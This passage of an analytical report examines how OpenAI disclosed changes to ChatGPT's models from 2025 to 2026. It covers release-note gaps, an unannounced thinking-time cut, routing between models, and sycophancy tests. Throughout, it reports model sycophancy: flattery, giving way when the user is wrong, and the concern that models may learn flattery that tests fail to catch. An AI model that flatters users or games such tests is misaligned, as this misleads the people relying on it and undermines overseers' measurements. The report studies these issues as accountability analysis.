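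OpenAI received the most points, 23 out of 37, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because some questions did not apply to Cohere. One person scored the companies and a co-author checked the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little. Under the paper's working definition, an update is silent unless the company links it to both a date and a named version. The April update would count as silent despite its entry in the release notes, because OpenAI never named the version.

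The April entry also falls short of an older standard. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) defined a change log as a description of each change to a model, which should come with a new version number and be clear to a technical reader. The entry has no version number, and "subtle changes" is too vague for a technical reader to know what changed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies had become less open overall. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Change logs are still among the index's 100 indicators, but the indicators range from training data to water use and the researchers had revised them, so the drop does not show that OpenAI's release notes got worse.

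The law does little to make companies disclose changes in a chatbot's personality. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law five months after the April update and is mainly about catastrophic risks, so it is unlikely to cover an ordinary change in tone. The EU's AI Act requires documentation for general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the European rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", without clearly defining when a company has to disclose it. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for substantial modifications, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. A company can change a chatbot's personality by editing a few lines of its system prompt, which takes almost no computing power.

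## Did the notes improve after OpenAI promised more?

The notes improved somewhat, but OpenAI kept its promises unevenly. After May 2025 it announced some small changes, including changes of tone, and admitted some mistakes. But it listed known limitations for only one week, and it left the launches of several important models off the page.

### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May 2025 about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed several improvements it would make. Many concern internal decisions, such as how much weight to give expert testers, and outsiders can't check those. They can check four others, at least in part:

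1. OpenAI would "proactively communicate" about updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones.
2. When it announced an incremental update, it would explain the known limitations, as it did for major launches.
3. It would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process.
4. In some cases, it planned to let interested users try a model in an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch.

OpenAI stated the first promise twice, and the second version is weaker. In the main list it committed to announcing updates "whether 'subtle' or not", but near the end of the post it wrote only that it would "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. It didn't promise to use the Model Release Notes, so an announcement in the ChatGPT release notes or a blog post counts too.

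On 22 August 2026, OpenAI's online Model Release Notes had 31 entries from after 2 May 2025, counting each heading as one entry. Nine are about changes to models that people were already using. The other 22 are about launches, retirements and Model Spec revisions.

### Small changes

OpenAI's first entry after the promise, dated 12 May 2025, described a very minor change. OpenAI had edited GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would use the image generator when a user wanted an image.

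In 2026 OpenAI announced several changes of tone. The 16 March entry on GPT-5.3 Instant is the most useful because it quotes some of the phrases that users should now see less often, such as "If you want…", so anyone could check the change in a few conversations. In the heading of the 22 January entry, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality through the system prompt. It gives less detail about its methods in most entries.

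OpenAI explained less about why it kept adjusting the tone. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", and 19 days later it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". The second change may have corrected the first, but OpenAI didn't connect them. Similarly, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3 Instant's better conversational flow in the launch entry, then cut back the model's teaser phrases 13 days later.

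The o4-mini rollback of 6 June 2025 is a more serious disclosure. In a single sentence, OpenAI wrote that it was withdrawing a snapshot less than a week old because its automated monitoring had detected "an increase in content flags". It had intended the snapshot to improve the length of the model's answers. Content flags are presumably automatic warnings that a message may break OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI didn't define the term or give any figures. Still, it gave a specific reason for a rollback that many users might never have noticed.

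However, neither the Model Release Notes nor the ChatGPT release notes have an entry for that snapshot's release. About a month after promising to announce even subtle updates, OpenAI had apparently released one without telling users, and disclosed it only when it had to withdraw it.

Two other updates appear in the ChatGPT release notes but not in the Model Release Notes. On 15 August 2025, eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was making the model's default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved. It called the change subtle and gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of what the model might now write. It also said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

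This is probably the best note OpenAI has written about a change in tone, since it covers the reason, the expected behaviour and the obvious risk. Its one weakness is its definition of sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", which is narrower than OpenAI's description in May. A model could avoid insincere compliments and still encourage a user's impulsive plans.

The other update, to GPT-5.5 Instant, came on 24 June 2026. OpenAI wrote that the model should adapt better when users "push back on an answer", instead of repeating its original approach. This helps when the user is right, but a model that also gives way more easily when the user is wrong is more sycophantic. The entry includes no test result showing whether OpenAI checked for this.

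OpenAI left this update off the page for no clear reason. It had put the previous GPT-5.5 Instant update, from 28 May, in both sets of notes with identical wording.

### Known limitations

For one week in June 2025, OpenAI kept its promise to explain limitations in the Model Release Notes. Only two of the 31 entries published after the promise have a section on limitations, and none after 10 June does.

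The first, dated 7 June, concerns an update to Advanced Voice, the feature that lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI warned that the update could slightly reduce audio quality and cause unexpected changes in tone and pitch. It also reported that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. By describing these faults in the model's behaviour, OpenAI gave the sort of information it had promised.

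The second section, in the 10 June launch entry for o3-pro, mostly lists missing features. The model could not generate images or use the canvas editing tool, and OpenAI had disabled temporary chats for it because of a technical problem.

The ChatGPT release notes include both of these sections and a third, from 13 June, in which OpenAI warned that an update to ChatGPT's search could make answers longer and that the model's reasoning sometimes appeared unexpectedly after simple questions. No later entry there, up to the end of October 2026, has a limitations section either, although OpenAI mentioned weaknesses of some new features in passing.

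Some later entries in the Model Release Notes include bad news, though not in a separate section. For example, in the GPT-5.5 Instant entry of May 2026, OpenAI tells users that they will lose canvas. But no later entry describes a weakness in the updated model's behaviour. OpenAI may have found nothing worth reporting for some updates, but that seems unlikely for every update over more than a year.

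### The thinking-time entry

In the 4 February 2026 entry on GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI disclosed the accidental cut to Extended thinking time along with some deliberate cuts. The entry shows that the notes can reveal changes like these, but that they can be late.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 January | OpenAI shortens Standard and Light, and also shortens Extended by mistake |
| 3 February | OpenAI shortens Standard again, by a small amount |
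| 4 February | OpenAI restores Extended to its earlier level |

The mistake affected people who had asked for more reasoning, and the label on their screen stayed the same after the cut. When OpenAI introduced the reasoning options in September 2025, it recommended the longer ones for difficult questions or "when the stakes are higher". Extended was the longest option for Plus subscribers, since only the more expensive Pro plan had Heavy.

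OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this, because users would have struggled to prove it. Response times vary anyway, and a slightly worse answer to a hard question is difficult to recognise. The entry also gives unusually precise dates.

Neither set of notes has an entry from January about the deliberate cuts. OpenAI knew about those on 10 January, so the later discovery of the mistake can't explain the delay. It also didn't publish the size of any change, so a subscriber could learn that Standard had become shorter twice in under a month, but not whether it had lost a tenth of its thinking time or half.

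OpenAI justified the January cuts by saying that users preferred faster responses, but it had been misled by the same kind of evidence in April 2025. Users notice immediately when an answer is fast, but may not learn until much later, if ever, that it is wrong. The entry doesn't mention any check on accuracy.

OpenAI added that it "periodically" adjusts default thinking times based on ongoing experiments. But this is the only entry on the page about such an adjustment, so OpenAI had either made few by then or not announced the others.

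### Missing launches

The Model Release Notes also have large gaps. The August 2026 copy has no launch entries for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Instant, and no entry for that month's change to free users' default model. OpenAI announced all of these elsewhere.

| Change | What the Model Release Notes have | Where OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | Its retirement in March 2026 | ChatGPT release notes |
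| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Three later changes to it | ChatGPT release notes and a blog post |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A mention of GPT-5.5 Thinking losing canvas | Launch post and system card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | An update 23 days later | ChatGPT release notes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as free users' default, August 2026 | Nothing | ChatGPT release notes and a blog post |

Someone who read only the Model Release Notes would first learn of GPT-5.2 when OpenAI changed its personality, and would not learn that GPT-5.1 had been in ChatGPT until OpenAI removed it. GPT-5.5 is the most surprising gap, because the ChatGPT release notes have no launch entry for it either. A reader would have needed to find the launch post or the system card.

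GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for everyone who used ChatGPT, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported that day. MacRumors was therefore a better guide to the new default than OpenAI's own Model Release Notes.

The August 2026 change affected the Free plan and Go, a cheap subscription. Free users moved from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026). Luna is the "fast and affordable" version of GPT-5.6, and Sol is the flagship, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* covers the change under the heading "Free users get more chats but a weaker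 model", although the higher version number suggests an upgrade.

OpenAI's entry in the ChatGPT release notes covers the benefits, including unlimited text chats and a button for harder questions, but not where Luna ranks among the GPT-5.6 models. The Model Release Notes are even less helpful. Their 9 July entry states that free users would not get GPT-5.6 Sol, and no later entry mentions Luna, so someone relying on the page on 22 August would have thought that free users still had GPT-5.5 Instant.

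The gaps probably arose because OpenAI had no firm rule about which changes belonged on which page. A delay in updating the page doesn't explain them, because OpenAI added an entry about the Model Spec on 18 August, nine months after the GPT-5.1 launch, and the launch was still missing.

### Switching models during a conversation

Even with a complete list of models, users could not always tell which one had written an answer, because ChatGPT has software called a router that can send a message to a different model from the one they selected. In its 3 October 2025 entry, OpenAI disclosed that it had been using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models.

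OpenAI had just trained GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations better, and reported that it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, if a user had selected a model that didn't reason before answering, the router would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. Paying users could still choose GPT-4o at the time, so someone who wrote to it about a crisis could get a reply from GPT-5 instead.

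OpenAI had good reasons to do this, given what had happened when people in distress talked to GPT-4o. But the practice had already begun before the October entry, and neither set of notes has an earlier entry announcing it. OpenAI referred readers to a recent blog post instead. It also wrote that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", which helps only those who already suspect a switch.

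The router doesn't alter any model, so OpenAI could argue that its promise about model updates didn't cover routing. But the effect on users is much like that of an unannounced update, because the tone changes suddenly in the middle of a conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning model, but noted that ChatGPT could still switch "for safety purposes".

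The October entry has no test results for the new training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, reports that the work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It compares the default model of 15 August with that of 3 October. The August model, used as the baseline, is the "warmer" GPT-5, which the Model Release Notes don't list.

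### Sycophancy tests and early access

OpenAI did begin testing for sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, claimed significant progress in minimising it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary that quotes the card, includes the main results, which compare GPT-4o with its successor, gpt-5-main, in two ways.

The offline test used a fixed set of realistic messages that might elicit a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, a drop of about 64% (lower is better). The card's sentence lists the scores in the opposite order from the models. The second test measured real conversations in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary.

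The second test matters more because it gives the A/B tests a measure of sycophancy, which they lacked in April. The two tests agree fairly well, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 did well only on the prepared messages. But the percentages are relative, so without the starting rate, nobody can work out how often GPT-5 still flattered people.

The GPT-4o in this comparison was probably the version OpenAI had restored in April, since the notes list no newer snapshot. If so, the restored model was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 on OpenAI's test. Neither this comparison nor the later study of GPT-4o and GPT-5 includes the version OpenAI withdrew.

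*GPT-5s Are Alive* treats the reduction as a large short-term improvement but warns that models may learn to flatter in ways people don't notice. A test that mainly caught obvious flattery would then give increasingly good scores while the problem remained.

OpenAI has published less about its tests of smaller updates. The August 2025 note on the warmer GPT-5 reports a sycophancy result without a number. In the October 2025 addendum, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance, which is related to sycophancy but not the same. Neither set of notes reports a sycophancy result for any of the tone changes of 2026. OpenAI may have run the tests each time, as it promised, but the notes don't show whether it did.

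The promise of opt-in alpha tests is harder to judge, because OpenAI planned them only for "some cases". Both sets of notes mention early testers, and the ChatGPT release notes include many betas of new features. But neither describes an alpha test that let ordinary users volunteer to try a new version of ChatGPT's default model before its launch. The closest thing to one is a temporary early-access switch for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI offered to Enterprise and Edu customers while it was already releasing the model to other subscribers.

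### The GPT-6 update of October 2026

OpenAI mentioned flattery in the notes again on 29 October 2026. In an entry recorded by Releasebot, it announced an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT that would make answers more concise and "reduce overly flattering language". The update was for Free and Go users and people who were not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only in the model that takes over when they reach their GPT-6 message limit.

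In some ways this is a clear improvement on April 2025. OpenAI named the problem in plain words, announced a fairly small change and explained who would get it. It also said that the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers was unchanged.

The entry also shows that GPT-6 was flattering enough to need correcting three weeks after OpenAI began giving it to free users. OpenAI wrote only "GPT-6", but Free and Go users had GPT-6 Luna while Plus and Pro subscribers mainly used GPT-6 Sol, so the update was presumably to Luna. The ChatGPT release notes don't mention the update, and they list the same announcement about usage limits twice under that date.

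OpenAI did not publish a sycophancy score with the entry or say whether its tests had caught the flattery before launch. It also did not explain why it left Sol, the main Plus and Pro model, unchanged. Sol may have flattered people less to begin with, or OpenAI may not yet have had a fix for it.
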